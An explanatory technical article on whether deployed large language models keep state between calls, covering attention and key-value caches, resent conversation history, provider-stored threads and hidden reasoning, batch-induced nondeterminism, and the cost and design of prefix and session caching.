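# Statefulness in deployed large language models: what is carried from one call to the next, and whether it amounts to memory

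## How a language model answers a call, and where information can be kept

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the program predicts the next piece of text well. When a company deploys the model, offering it to users through an app or a programming interface, the weights normally stay fixed, so what users type does not change them.

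Chatbots nevertheless carry information forward. They can resume a conversation where it left off, and since 2024 ChatGPT has had a memory feature that stores personal details and preferences for later sessions (Fu, Liu and colleagues, *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, 2026). Computer scientists call a system stateful if earlier inputs can change how it responds to a new one, and stateless if they cannot. People who build and study language models apply both words to them, and much of the disagreement arises because some mean the weights, others the server that runs them, and others the whole product. Following a single call, meaning one request to a model and the response to it, helps in deciding which word to use.

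### From messages to tokens

In an example from Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, a user gives the name Alex and mentions working on machine learning. The model replies, and the user asks, "What did I say I work on?" The application then sends the server all three messages in one request, with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant that remembers our conversation." The server needs no record of the earlier exchange to answer correctly, because the answer is in the request.

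The server first joins the messages into one long string. Zechner (2025), a software developer, reproduced the format for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The string opens with a marker for the start of a system message, followed by the model's identity, a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, the current date and a reasoning level. The application's own instructions come next (in this example, to respond only in riddles), then descriptions of the available tools in something close to program code. Commercial providers also add text that users never see. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, for example, shows a hidden system message before everything the programmer wrote. *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem* (Ronacher, 2025) observes that the model processes both the user's words and its own earlier replies as tokens, distinguished only by the markers.

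Tokens are the units in which the model handles text, usually words or fragments of words. A tokenizer cuts the string into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account in one call. The input and the reply both count toward this limit, as do the reasoning tokens that many models generate before the visible answer. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. It equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so one million tokens would be about 2,500 pages. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the window as a "working memory", in contrast to the much larger body of text used in training.

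### Attention, prefill and decoding

Each token number selects a vector (a list of numbers), and these vectors pass through a stack of layers. In the standard design, the transformer, each layer has one part that processes every position in the text separately and another, called attention, that moves information between positions.

A lecture module from the University of Virginia sets out the steps. At each position *i*, the layer multiplies the incoming vector by three matrices of weights, which gives a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then compares the query with the key at every position up to and including *i*:

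score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, for every j ≤ i

The dot is a dot product and *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function converts the scores into positive proportions that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for position *i* is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its proportion. A position's key helps determine how much it counts, and its value is what it contributes. Real models run many such comparisons in parallel in every layer. In the example with Alex, the model can answer correctly only if information from the words "machine learning" reaches the end of the prompt this way, either directly or through positions in between.

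In these models, a token can attend to earlier tokens but not later ones. Its key and value in the higher layers depend on earlier tokens, because the lower layers have already mixed in their information. Later tokens can't change either vector, so a server can compute both once and keep them in a store called the key-value cache.

The server processes a call in two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill, it runs all the prompt's tokens through the layers in parallel and fills the cache (*LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution*, 2026). The result at the last position is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the server picks one, usually with some randomness. At each decoding step, the server feeds the latest chosen token back in, and each layer compares that token's query with all the keys in the cache. Each step reads the entire cache and adds one new key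 and value per layer (Li, Wang and Chen, *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, 2026). Decoding stops when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or the reply reaches a preset length (*SLIM*, 2026).

Generating a reply does not change the model's weights. Servers used to free the cache once the reply was complete, but many now keep it for a while in case a later call begins with the same tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that anything the user wants the next call to take from this one has to be in the new prompt.

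Chat applications resend the earlier conversation without showing the user. *SwiftCache* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation as a sequence of independent requests, each of which joins the previous content to the user's current input. In the real conversations examined in the paper, 90% of user prompts were shorter than 132 tokens, while one session in ten exceeded 13,000 tokens in total. Late in a long session, nearly all of a request is therefore old text. If every turn adds 300 tokens, the twentieth request carries 6,000 tokens, and the twenty requests together carry 63,000.

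### What counts as state

Control engineers defined state precisely long before anyone deployed a language model. *Topic 5 addendum* (2010), a set of slides from an MIT course on aerospace systems, defines a memoryless system as one whose output at any time depends only on the input at that time. Examples are a spring and an electrical circuit made only of resistors. If the output also depends on past inputs, the state at a given moment is the information needed, together with the inputs from then on, to predict every later output.

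A machine that keeps a running total will hold 7 whether someone enters 2 and then 5, or 3 and then 4. From then on, the same entries produce the same outputs in both cases, so the number 7 is all the state there is. The machine could instead store the full list of entries and add them up each time, and that list would serve as a state just as well. According to the MIT slides, a system's state can be chosen in infinitely many ways. For a language model, the candidates include the text of a conversation and the vectors that a server computes from it.

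Oppenheim and Verghese, in MIT's *State-Space Models*, ask how much one really needs to know about past inputs, given the present input, in order to determine the present output. For a stateless system the answer is nothing at all. With *w* for the weights, *x* for the new input and *y* for the output, such a system has the form

y = f(w, x)

A stateful system has a further ingredient *s*, left over from earlier inputs, and a rule for updating it:

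y = f(w, s, x), with s′ = g(s, x)

Here s′ is the state the next call starts from. The pair has the same structure as the general state-space model in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Signals, Systems and Inference* (2018), with the weights written separately because they stay constant. In a language model, *g* may also use the weights and the reply, which the formula omits for brevity. If *y* changes when *x* is held fixed and what came before is varied, the system has state.

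A model can give different replies to the same question without having kept anything from an earlier call. The difference may be due to chance, since OpenAI warns programmers that identical requests may produce different outputs. A fair test therefore compares the probabilities of the possible replies, or two runs with the same random draws. The difference may also come from the date, which the gpt-oss format includes, so a model may answer "What day is it?" differently each day.

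### One test, three boundaries

The result of the test depends on where one draws the system boundary, which separates what is inside the system from what arrives from outside.

Suppose first that only the weights are inside. The input is then the complete token sequence, old messages included. The same sequence gives the same probabilities whatever calls came before it, so the stateless formula fits. Even here, though, the result depends on the size of the unit that one calls an input. In *PrefillShare* (2026), the equation for a forward pass is

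(y, ΔC) = F(x, C)

where *C* is the existing cache and ΔC is what the pass adds to it. During decoding, *x* is a single token. Taken token by token, generation has exactly the shape of the stateful formula, with the cache in the place of *s*. But the cache now has to be inside the boundary, and prefill starts with an empty one, so this state need not outlive the call.

The system can also be defined as the server plus a cache that it keeps between calls. When an application sends the full conversation, the server has already processed most of it. Microsoft's *Prompt caching* states that this affects only delay and cost, not the content of the output. If that is right, the server is stateless with respect to its text. It is stateful if *y* includes response time, which can carry information about earlier calls. OpenAI recommends separate cache keys for separate customers, partly so that nobody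 can submit guessed prompts and learn from the cache hits what others have sent. *Stateful Large Language Model Serving with Pensieve* (Yu, Lin and Li, 2023) refers to this kind of retention when it calls the servers of the day "stateless across requests" and its own server, which kept the processed history, stateful.

Inside the server, the input can be defined even more narrowly. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains that when the history is in the cache, the model processes only the newly appended tokens. If only those tokens count as the input, the reply also depends on the cache. Without it, the model can't answer "What did I say I work on?" until the server rebuilds the cache from the text.

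If the boundary includes the whole product, the input is only what the user has just typed, and the product is stateful by this test. The same question gets a different reply depending on whether Alex has already mentioned machine learning. OpenAI's guide to conversation state calls each text generation request "independent and stateless", but it also recommends the company's Responses API, a programming interface that can keep the conversation for the programmer, because it is stateful. These descriptions are compatible because a programmer can send a new message with a reference to the previous response, and the service supplies the rest of the history. OpenAI still bills for all the earlier input tokens in the chain, which is consistent with the first description, since the model still receives the old text as input.

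### The places where information can be kept

The boundary test shows whether something carries over from one call to the next, but not where it is kept. Some places keep information much longer than others. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) borrows terms from network engineering that fit these differences fairly well: soft state is information in a temporary cache, session state lasts as long as a user's session, and hard state is long-term.

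A key-value cache that outlives its call is soft state. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes or, at a higher price, an hour, and each use restarts that period. For its newer models, OpenAI offers a minimum of 30 minutes or 12 hours, and it gives 24 hours as the maximum. Some recent models replace the growing cache in some of their layers with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates at every token. The serving system determines how long that block lasts, and may carry it into the next stretch of input or reset it.

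Conversation records last longer. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, but a programmer can switch this off. Items in its long-running conversation objects have no 30-day limit. A memory store is a file or database outside the model from which a program copies selected text into later calls. In MemGPT, a 2023 design that the Virginia module describes, the model itself calls tools to add, search and replace entries in the store.

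| Place | Who or what writes it | How long it lasts | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, through training | Until the developer changes or replaces the model | No, only as numbers |
| Request text | The user and the application; the provider adds hidden parts | One call, unless someone sends it again | Yes, apart from hidden or encrypted parts |
| Key-value cache | The server, as the model processes each token | One call, or from minutes to a day if the provider keeps it | Not directly, though software can recover text from it |
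| Recurrent state | The server, updating it at every token | As long as the serving system carries it forward | No, though trained classifiers can infer some facts from it |
| Provider's conversation record | The provider's service, from messages, replies and tool results | Often 30 days; in some services with no fixed limit | Mostly |
| Memory store | The user, the application, or the model through tools | Until someone or some program deletes or overwrites it | Usually, since most stores hold text |

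Items marked "not readable" in the last column can still reveal private information. Fu and colleagues report earlier work in which a provider that held the cache could reconstruct the user's prompt, because cache entries correspond one by one to tokens. An entry in a recurrent state has no such correspondence, since it blends contributions from many tokens, but Fu and colleagues' own classifiers could still infer private facts from a small part of the state. Request text, which looks like the most open item in the table, can include material that programmers can't read. The Responses API returns a model's reasoning in encrypted form, and programmers who manage the history themselves have to send it back that way.

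The places also differ in how their contents get back into the computation. A conversation record or memory store affects the model only after a program converts part of it into tokens and adds them to the prompt, where they take up limited space in the context window. A retained cache or recurrent state enters the layers directly, as numbers. Every call uses the weights, and in ordinary use no call changes them.

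People disagree about which of these count as state or as memory, and four views recur. The first is that a language model is stateless because it is a fixed function of the text in the request. The second is that the model's state is the key-value cache, which the model builds up as it reads and writes. The third is that the deployed system as a whole remembers, including its records and memory stores. The fourth and strictest view reserves the word "memory" for continual learning, in which the inputs a network processes during use cause lasting changes in the network itself.

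## The case that a language model is stateless

A conversation does not change a model's weights, so copies made before and after it would be identical. The developer might later train a new version on the conversation, but that version would have a different set of weights. In *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, OpenAI promises not to train on data from its programming interface unless the customer explicitly consents.

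A provider runs many copies of a model, and any copy can continue a conversation if the application sends it the full history. This also supports the view that the model is stateless. OpenAI keeps cached results on individual machines but sends some requests to other machines when traffic is heavy, so a call may reach a machine that has never handled the conversation. That machine has to do more computation, but it can still answer because the request contains the earlier messages.

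A copy of a language model that answered the first ten turns of a conversation is no better placed to answer the eleventh than a copy that answered none, provided both receive the transcript. A doctor who hands over a patient, by contrast, still knows things that never went into the notes. More generally, Hu and colleagues write that language models have no "intrinsic memory mechanism".

### Resending the conversation

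In a short example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the first request contains one message, "Hello, Claude", which is 12 tokens with its formatting, and the reply is "Hello!" To continue, the application resends the greeting and the reply, followed by a new question, "Can you describe LLMs to me?" The answer is 309 tokens long, and a third request would have to include that answer too.

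| Request | What the application sends | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First | The greeting | 12 |
| Second | The greeting, the reply and the question about LLMs | 30 |
| Third | All of that, the 309-token answer and a new question | About 340, plus the new question |

A programmer can write the "Hello!" in the second request. Anthropic tells programmers that they can write the model's earlier replies themselves, and in its example the programmer does. With Claude 4.5 and earlier models, a programmer can even write the start of the model's next reply. In one example the programmer supplies "The answer is (" and the model continues with "C". Newer Claude models don't accept this, but they still accept invented replies earlier in the conversation. The model has no record of its own to check them against.

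Resending is expensive in long conversations. If every turn adds *t* tokens, the request for turn *n* carries *nt* tokens, and all the requests up to that point carry

t + 2t + … + nt = t · n(n + 1)/2

With 500 tokens per turn, a conversation of 20 turns contains 10,000 tokens of text, but the application sends 500 × 20 × 21/2 = 105,000 input tokens across its 20 requests. Doubling the length to 40 turns roughly quadruples the total, to 410,000. The formula slightly overstates the total because the model's newest reply becomes input only in the next request. If 400 of each turn's 500 tokens are the reply, the total for 20 turns is 97,000.

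Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Fable 5.2 at eight dollars per million input tokens, so sending 105,000 tokens costs 84 cents. Sending each token only once would cost 8 cents. Prefix caching removes most of the repeated computation, and OpenAI discounts reused tokens by up to 95%, but the model still needs the whole history for every turn because it doesn't keep the conversation between calls. Requests have grown large enough that in October 2026 Anthropic raised the maximum size of a single request from 32 to 128 megabytes.

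### Conversations stored by the provider

Some interfaces spare the application this work. OpenAI's Responses API does so when the application sends the identifier of the previous response with a new message. A program can also resume an OpenAI conversation object in another session or on another device. Anthropic introduced a similar beta feature, message threads, on November 2, 2026. The server keeps the conversation, and the application sends only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

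People who hold the stateless view say this is stored text put back into the prompt, though to the application it looks like a model that remembers. A contributor to *Responses API*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, explains that the service uses the identifier to look up the earlier requests and build a new one from them. If the new request is too long for the context window, it fails like any other. *Multi-Turn Conversations*, from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, describes the company's own version in similar terms, with a server that "traverses the full chain on every request."

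OpenAI's rules are consistent with the view that the model is stateless. OpenAI still counts old messages as input and bills for them. General instructions that a programmer sends in a separate field apply only to that request, while instructions sent as a message stay in the chain. The service therefore carries over only a specific list of items.

OpenAI also offers a mode in which the application holds a connection open and the service keeps recent responses in memory. If the service can't find the response that an identifier refers to, the programmer has to drop the identifier and send the full input. This would not work if the identifier stood for something the model had learned that was missing from the text. In the same mode, a program can start two separate continuations from one response. Each includes the shared history but not the other's later messages, as one would expect if both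 began with a copy of the same record.

The service is still stateful because it keeps the record. On the stateless view, that record is outside the model, just as a transcript on the user's own computer would be.

### What happens to hidden reasoning

Providers usually show users at most a summary of the reasoning that a model generates before it answers. In Anthropic's example of a multiple-choice question, the visible answer is the letter C, but the response, including the reasoning, uses 32 output tokens. On the next turn, the model can use the hidden reasoning only if someone includes it in the input.

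A user might ask a model to choose a secret number and answer yes-or-no questions about it. The model may choose 37 in its reasoning and reply, "I have one." If the service drops that reasoning before the next turn, the model can still answer "Is it even?", but its input no longer contains the number it chose. Similarly, if a user asks why the model recommended something and the earlier reasoning is gone, the model has to construct an explanation from the visible conversation.

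Providers differ in how they handle reasoning from earlier turns, and the defaults have changed. For models before GPT-5.6, OpenAI by default omits this reasoning but keeps the messages and answers. For GPT-5.6 models, it includes the earlier reasoning by default if it is available. Programmers can override the newer default, for instance to save space in the context window. Reasoning can be reused only within one model family, so OpenAI omits the earlier reasoning if an application switches from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 mid-conversation.

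If OpenAI stores the responses, it can supply the reasoning from earlier turns itself. Otherwise, the application has to send that reasoning back in encrypted form. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, explains that when the provider keeps no session, the application has to carry everything the next turn will need, and that encryption lets it carry the reasoning without being able to read or change it.

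The post also has some evidence that models use this material when it comes back. The author took an encrypted block from a session in which the model had reasoned about a particular number and placed it in a new session on a different account. The same number appeared unprompted in the new session's output. Most such attempts had no visible effect, so the result shows that a model can use the reasoning, but not how often it does. The stateless view predicts this result, because the second session had no history of its own and the information arrived in the request.

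Anthropic has since restricted this kind of transfer. Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. If another account sends a reasoning block from Sonnet 5.5, the service removes it before the model receives the request. A conversation that moves from Claude Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 keeps its earlier reasoning, but one that moves from Fable 5.2 to another model loses the reasoning Fable produced, unless the new model is Fable's twin, Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable 5.2 also requires the history to be intact, so an application gets an error if it edits an earlier message and then returns reasoning from a later turn.

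Companies that host open-weight models face the same choice. Fireworks AI has one mode that removes reasoning whenever the user sends a new message and another that keeps it. In the first mode, the model can still use its reasoning across a series of tool calls for a single user message. Fireworks AI also lets customers train models, and it advises them to serve a model in the same mode they used to train it.

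| Arrangement | Where the reasoning is between turns | What the next turn can consult |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6, default setting | In OpenAI's records, or encrypted in the application's | Earlier messages and answers only |
| GPT-5.6 models, responses stored | In OpenAI's records | Earlier reasoning as well, within one model family |
| GPT-5.6 models, nothing stored | Encrypted, in the application's records | The same, if the application sends everything back |
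| Claude Fable 5.2, history resent | In blocks that the application keeps | Earlier reasoning, if it comes from the right account and the history is unedited |
| Fireworks AI, mode that removes reasoning | Dropped when the user sends a new message | Earlier messages and answers only |

What is carried from one call to the next can greatly affect a model's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) concerns puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The benchmark's standard test program discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The model still received a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the program also cut off the oldest messages. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under these conditions.

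OpenAI then kept the reasoning and, instead of cutting off old messages, used compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model needed about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Both settings changed between the two runs, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed. But the weights were the same, so the gain came from what the surrounding software supplied in each call, which fits the stateless view well. Someone who knew only the weights therefore could not have predicted either score.

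### Why the same prompt can get different answers

If a model is a fixed function of its input, the same input should always give the same probabilities, but on ordinary servers they can vary slightly. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, demonstrates this most clearly.

"Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" reports a test in which an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was set to 0, so the server always took the most probable token. The model still gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them continued by saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other 8 said "New York City".

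The explanation begins with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the sum is rounded. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Servers process requests from several users together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. When a batch is small, the software may split one long sum among several processor cores to keep them all busy, then add up the partial results. With a larger batch, each core can do a whole sum. The same numbers are therefore added in a different order, so the results can differ very slightly. Usually this has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first. The model then continues from a different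 text, and the answers drift further apart.

Thinking Machines tested this explanation by rewriting the operations so that the order of addition stayed the same for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The change slowed the server. On a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some improvements.

A server gives exactly the same results whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests. A single user sees variation because the other requests change, and the user can't control or even see them. Thinking Machines found that the unpredictable order in which processor cores finish, an older explanation for the variation, plays no part in ordinary text generation. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

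The formula for a stateless system therefore needs one more term:

y = f(w, x, b)

where *b* describes the batch in which the request happens to run. This links calls that run at the same time. It isn't memory, because *b* does not come from earlier inputs and the server doesn't carry it forward. Nor does anything that other users have written get into the reply. For a given batch size, it makes no difference whether their requests are about tax forms or poetry.

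However, a chance effect of server load can last once it is in the text. If a reply says "Queens" and the application resends that reply with the next question, every later turn has "Queens" in its input. After the load has passed, its effect remains only in the transcript.

The key-value cache is harder to reconcile with the stateless view. Thinking Machines points out that some software adds up the cached part of a text separately from the new part. The order of addition then depends on how much of the text was already cached, possibly by an earlier call. In principle, that call could change which token is chosen in a later reply when two are nearly tied, even though both requests are complete and the model is the same. By a strict test such a server does have state, though only a rounding difference affects the reply. Software that lays out cached and new entries in the same way, as Thinking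 Machines' version does, avoids the problem.

### The limits of the description

Calling a language model stateless is informative about how it works, because applications send it the whole conversation again and a copy that has never seen the conversation can carry on. One could object that any machine is stateless if its whole past counts as input, and mathematically that is fair. A machine that keeps a running total would be stateless too if someone had to re-enter every number before each addition, but nobody uses an adding machine that way.

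The claim that a language model is stateless is about the model, so its defenders can readily concede that it explains much less about the service people use. To someone who returns to a long conversation, the replies may seem to come from one partner who has been there all along. The weights alone don't explain this impression. It depends on the software that keeps the record and decides which parts of it to send. If an Anthropic message thread has expired, or a change of model has removed the earlier reasoning, the same new question can get a worse answer from the same weights.

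## The case that the key-value cache is the model's state

When a language model writes the tenth word of a reply, its layers use keys and values saved from the prompt and earlier words instead of processing all that text again. Some engineers therefore consider the key-value cache to be the model's state. In their view, the model works from the cache, and the transcript is how the conversation is sent to the server.

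### What a layer stores and what the next token reads

Suppose a prompt is "My name is Alex" and each word is one token. During prefill, every layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It caches the keys and values and discards the queries, because a token's query helps compute only the output at that token's own position.

Suppose the reply begins with "Hello". To predict the next word, the server runs only "Hello" through the layers. The first layer computes a query, a key and a value for it and adds the key and value to its cache, which now has five entries. The layer compares the query with all five keys and combines the five values based on how well their keys match. After further processing, the result goes to the second layer, which does the same with its own keys and values for the same words, and so on through the last layer.

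Without a cache, the server would have to recompute the keys and values of "My name is Alex" for each new token. Because the higher layers build on the lower ones, it would have to run the whole text through every layer each time. For a 100-token reply to a 1,000-token prompt, it would process 1,000 tokens, then 1,001, and so on up to 1,099, for a total of 104,950, compared with 1,099 with the cache.

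Hu and colleagues explain that reusing the cache spares the server the large matrix multiplications for old tokens. The server must still compare each new token's query with every old key, so the work per token grows with the length of the conversation, though much more slowly than it would without a cache.

### How large the cache gets

The parallel comparisons in an attention layer are called heads, and each has its own shorter vectors. To save memory, many models let a group of query heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head. The size of the cache in bytes is

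2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

For each token, the cache stores a key and a value for every key-value head in every layer. The head dimension is the number of entries in each key or value. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit (two-byte) numbers therefore needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB, per token. A server can record the token itself as a four-byte number. At 131,072 tokens, the cache takes up 40 GiB, or about 43 GB. Models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), and those in data centres have 80 to 192 GB of memory, according to *Agent Memory Below the Prompt* (Shkolnikov, 2026). One conversation of that length could fill about half the memory of an 80 GB GPU.

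Some current models need even more memory. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a 33-billion-parameter model for coding agents, released on October 24, 2026. It has 52 layers and 8 key-value heads, and its cache uses 208 KiB per token, which fits the formula if the head dimension is 128. At the model's maximum of 524,288 tokens, the cache would reach 104 GiB. The weights take up about 66 GB at the same precision, so a single conversation could occupy more memory than the model itself.

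Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses only 33 KiB of cache per token. Of its 93 layers, 69 replace the growing cache with a fixed-size recurrent state, and the other 24 store keys and values in compressed form. The size of the cache therefore depends heavily on a model's design and is a poor indicator of its abilities. Raschka, in *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery*, describes the per-token figures as estimates that assume 16-bit numbers and a single conversation.

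*Stateful Inference for Low-Latency Multi-Agent Tool Calling* (Norgren, 2026) incorrectly gives the size of the key-value cache for 1,000 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B as 524 MB. That figure uses the model's full width of 4,096, as if every query head had its own keys and values. The model has 8 key-value heads of 128 dimensions each, so the correct size is 131 MB.

The formula also overstates the memory needed by models in which some layers attend only to recent tokens. Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers, and 40 of them attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. At 4,096 tokens the formula gives 1,536 MiB, but a server that discarded the keys and values that those 40 layers can no longer use would need 576 MiB.

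### Keeping the cache after the call

A server that keeps the caches of many conversations between calls has to organise them. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, divides the cache into pages, much as an operating system divides a computer's memory. A conversation's pages can lie anywhere in memory, and two conversations that open with the same instructions can share the pages for those instructions.

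When a new request arrives, the server checks whether it already has the opening part of the prompt. Anthropic uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entire prompt up to a marked point. The server looks for the fingerprint of the full prompt and, if it finds none, steps backward one block (roughly a message or part of one) at a time.

In Anthropic's example, the first request has 10 blocks, and the server stores an entry at block 10. The second has 15 blocks, so the server steps back to block 10, reuses the stored vectors up to that block and stores a new entry at block 15. The third has 35 blocks. The server checks at most 20 positions, starting at block 35, so it stops at block 16 and misses the entry at block 15. It then processes the whole prompt from the beginning, although the vectors are still stored. Programmers can avoid this by marking a second point for caching.

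SGLang, another open-source program, arranges cached prompts in a tree instead. Prompts with the same opening share a trunk, and a branch starts wherever two prompts diverge. The server follows a new prompt along the tree until the tokens no longer match and reuses everything up to that point. In Norgren's version, when memory runs out, the server removes the branch tips that have gone unused the longest, which keeps shared instructions and discards the ends of old conversations.

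With either method, the match has to be exact from the first token on, because every key and value above the first layer depends on the tokens before it. If an application puts the current time at the top of its prompt, each request starts differently, and the server can reuse nothing after that point. Anthropic warns that some programming languages, such as Swift and Go, shuffle the order of fields when they write out a tool call, which breaks the match even though the meaning is the same.

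GPU memory is fast but scarce, so servers move idle caches elsewhere. In notes on the technique, Lockwood describes four levels of storage: the GPU's own memory, the server's main memory, its solid-state drive and remote storage. The vectors have to return to the GPU before the model can use them, and the transfer can take longer than the computation. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, loading the cache for 5,000 old tokens took about 75 milliseconds, while computing 256 new ones took 27 milliseconds. With 50,000 old tokens, loading accounted for 86% of the total time.

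SwiftCache uses idle memory on neighbouring GPUs that run other models, because the link between GPUs is more than ten times as fast as the link to main memory. It also keeps only the layer in use on the model's own GPU. The slowest 1% of waits for a first token were up to 69% shorter than with vLLM and SGLang.

A cached prefix can be reused only on a machine that stores it. OpenAI therefore routes requests partly by a hash of the prompt's opening tokens, so requests that begin alike tend to reach the same machine. If these requests exceed 15 per minute, some may overflow to other machines.

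### How long caches last and what they cost

For GPT-5.6 and later models, each use of a cached prefix extends OpenAI's default 30-minute lifetime, but it doesn't restart the 12-hour one. Writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours. Reading costs a tenth of the ordinary price on most of these models. If ten requests share a prefix, one write and nine reads cost

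1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15

times the price of processing the prefix once, compared with 10 times without caching. At the 12-hour rate, the total is 3.4. The short lifetime pays for itself the first time a prefix is reused, and the long one the second time.

Anthropic's cache entries last five minutes by default, counted from the start of a request. If a reply takes four minutes to generate, the user has about one minute to respond before the entry expires. Reading from the cache is cheaper on Anthropic's newest models, and on Claude Fable 5.2 it costs a fortieth of the ordinary input price. Ten requests on that model that share a 100,000-token prefix cost $1.18 for the prefix, compared with $8.00 without caching.

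Google Cloud's *Context cache overview* describes two kinds of caching for the Gemini models. Automatic caching keeps prefixes in memory and, for some recent models, moves them to durable storage when memory runs short. Every automatic entry expires within 24 hours, and most expire sooner. Customers can also create a named cache and pay for its storage. A named cache lasts 60 minutes by default, but the customer can keep it indefinitely or delete it at any time.

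| | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | Anthropic | Google, automatic caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour | At most 24 hours, usually less |
| Price of writing, with ordinary input as 1 | 1.25 or 2.5 | 1.25 or 2 | 1 |
| Price of reading | 0.1, or 0.05 on two models | 0.1, 0.05 or 0.025, depending on the model | 0.1 |
| One write and nine reads, at the shorter lifetime and the 0.1 reading price | 2.15 | 2.15 | 1.9 |
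| Which requests can share an entry | Those from one organisation and region | Those from one workspace, or one organisation on some cloud platforms | Those from one project |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets customers clear a cache by hand. OpenAI may hold the vectors in encrypted form on storage attached to the GPU for up to 24 hours. Anthropic keeps them only in memory and deletes them promptly, "though not immediately", once they expire.

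Under OpenAI's guaranteed cache lifetime, a customer who reuses a prefix within 30 minutes is entitled to the lower rate, but OpenAI doesn't promise that the server still has the vectors. If the server has lost them, it can compute them again, and the customer may notice only a longer wait.

### Servers that keep a session's cache on purpose

Most prefix caches keep whatever the server has room for, in case a later request can use it. Several systems from 2026 are instead designed to preserve a session's cache. Norgren, who works at LayerScale, considers stateful serving the right foundation for agents, programs in which a model works through a task by calling tools. Each step adds a little text to a long history. Norgren estimates that in a typical five-turn task, 85 to 95% of each prompt is the same as in the turn before.

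LayerScale's server keeps the cache for the whole session and processes only the new tokens. Norgren compared it with vLLM and SGLang, running Llama 3.1 8B on the same GPU. In a six-turn bug-fixing task, LayerScale's median turn took 624 milliseconds, against 1,338 for vLLM and 1,400 for SGLang. In a 35-turn programming task, its median turn was 4.2 times faster, but the complete task was about twice as fast, taking 31 seconds instead of 64.

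The cache's contribution to this speed advantage is unclear. Norgren blames the rivals' slowness on reprocessing the full conversation at every turn, but both had prefix caching switched on. LayerScale's server also guesses upcoming tokens from earlier text and checks several at a time, which works well for repetitive tool calls. The tests did not measure the effects of the cache and the token guessing separately.

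Norgren (2026), in *Attention Once Is All You Need*, takes the idea further by adding data to the cache continuously, whether or not anyone asks a question. In a test with artificial stock prices, the program sent the model a simple question, such as whether the trend was up or down, after each batch of 55 new price records. By the end, the model's context had grown from about 2,600 to 14,800 tokens. Answers took 43 milliseconds on average, while the other engines running the same model took 106 to 254.

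The server had done most of the computation before the question arrived, so the figures show a shorter wait but not necessarily less computation. Norgren also describes the waiting time as independent of context length, but this can be only approximately true, because the question's tokens must still attend to every cached key. On a 15-question test of quality, LayerScale and three of the four other engines scored 53.3%, and the fourth scored 46.7%, a difference of one answer. Keeping the cache apparently did not reduce quality, though a test this small would not detect a subtle effect.

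Shkolnikov worked on a laptop, where the gains are larger because the hardware is slower. Ten agents can't all keep their caches in the laptop's memory, so the system writes each agent's cache to disk and reloads it when that agent's turn comes. The files survive a restart. These are the median waits for the first token with Gemma 3 12B:

| Length of context | No cache | Cache on disk | Cache in memory |
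|---|---|---|---|
| 1K tokens | 4.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.7 s |
| 4K tokens | 15.7 s | 0.6 s | 0.7 s |
| 16K tokens | 74.2 s | 0.8 s | 0.9 s |
| 32K tokens | 172.1 s | 1.8 s | 1.3 s |

For the longest context, the wait is 136 times shorter with the cache in memory and 95 times shorter with it on disk. For short contexts, disk is slightly faster because the program reads one small file from start to finish, whereas the copy in memory is scattered across many places.

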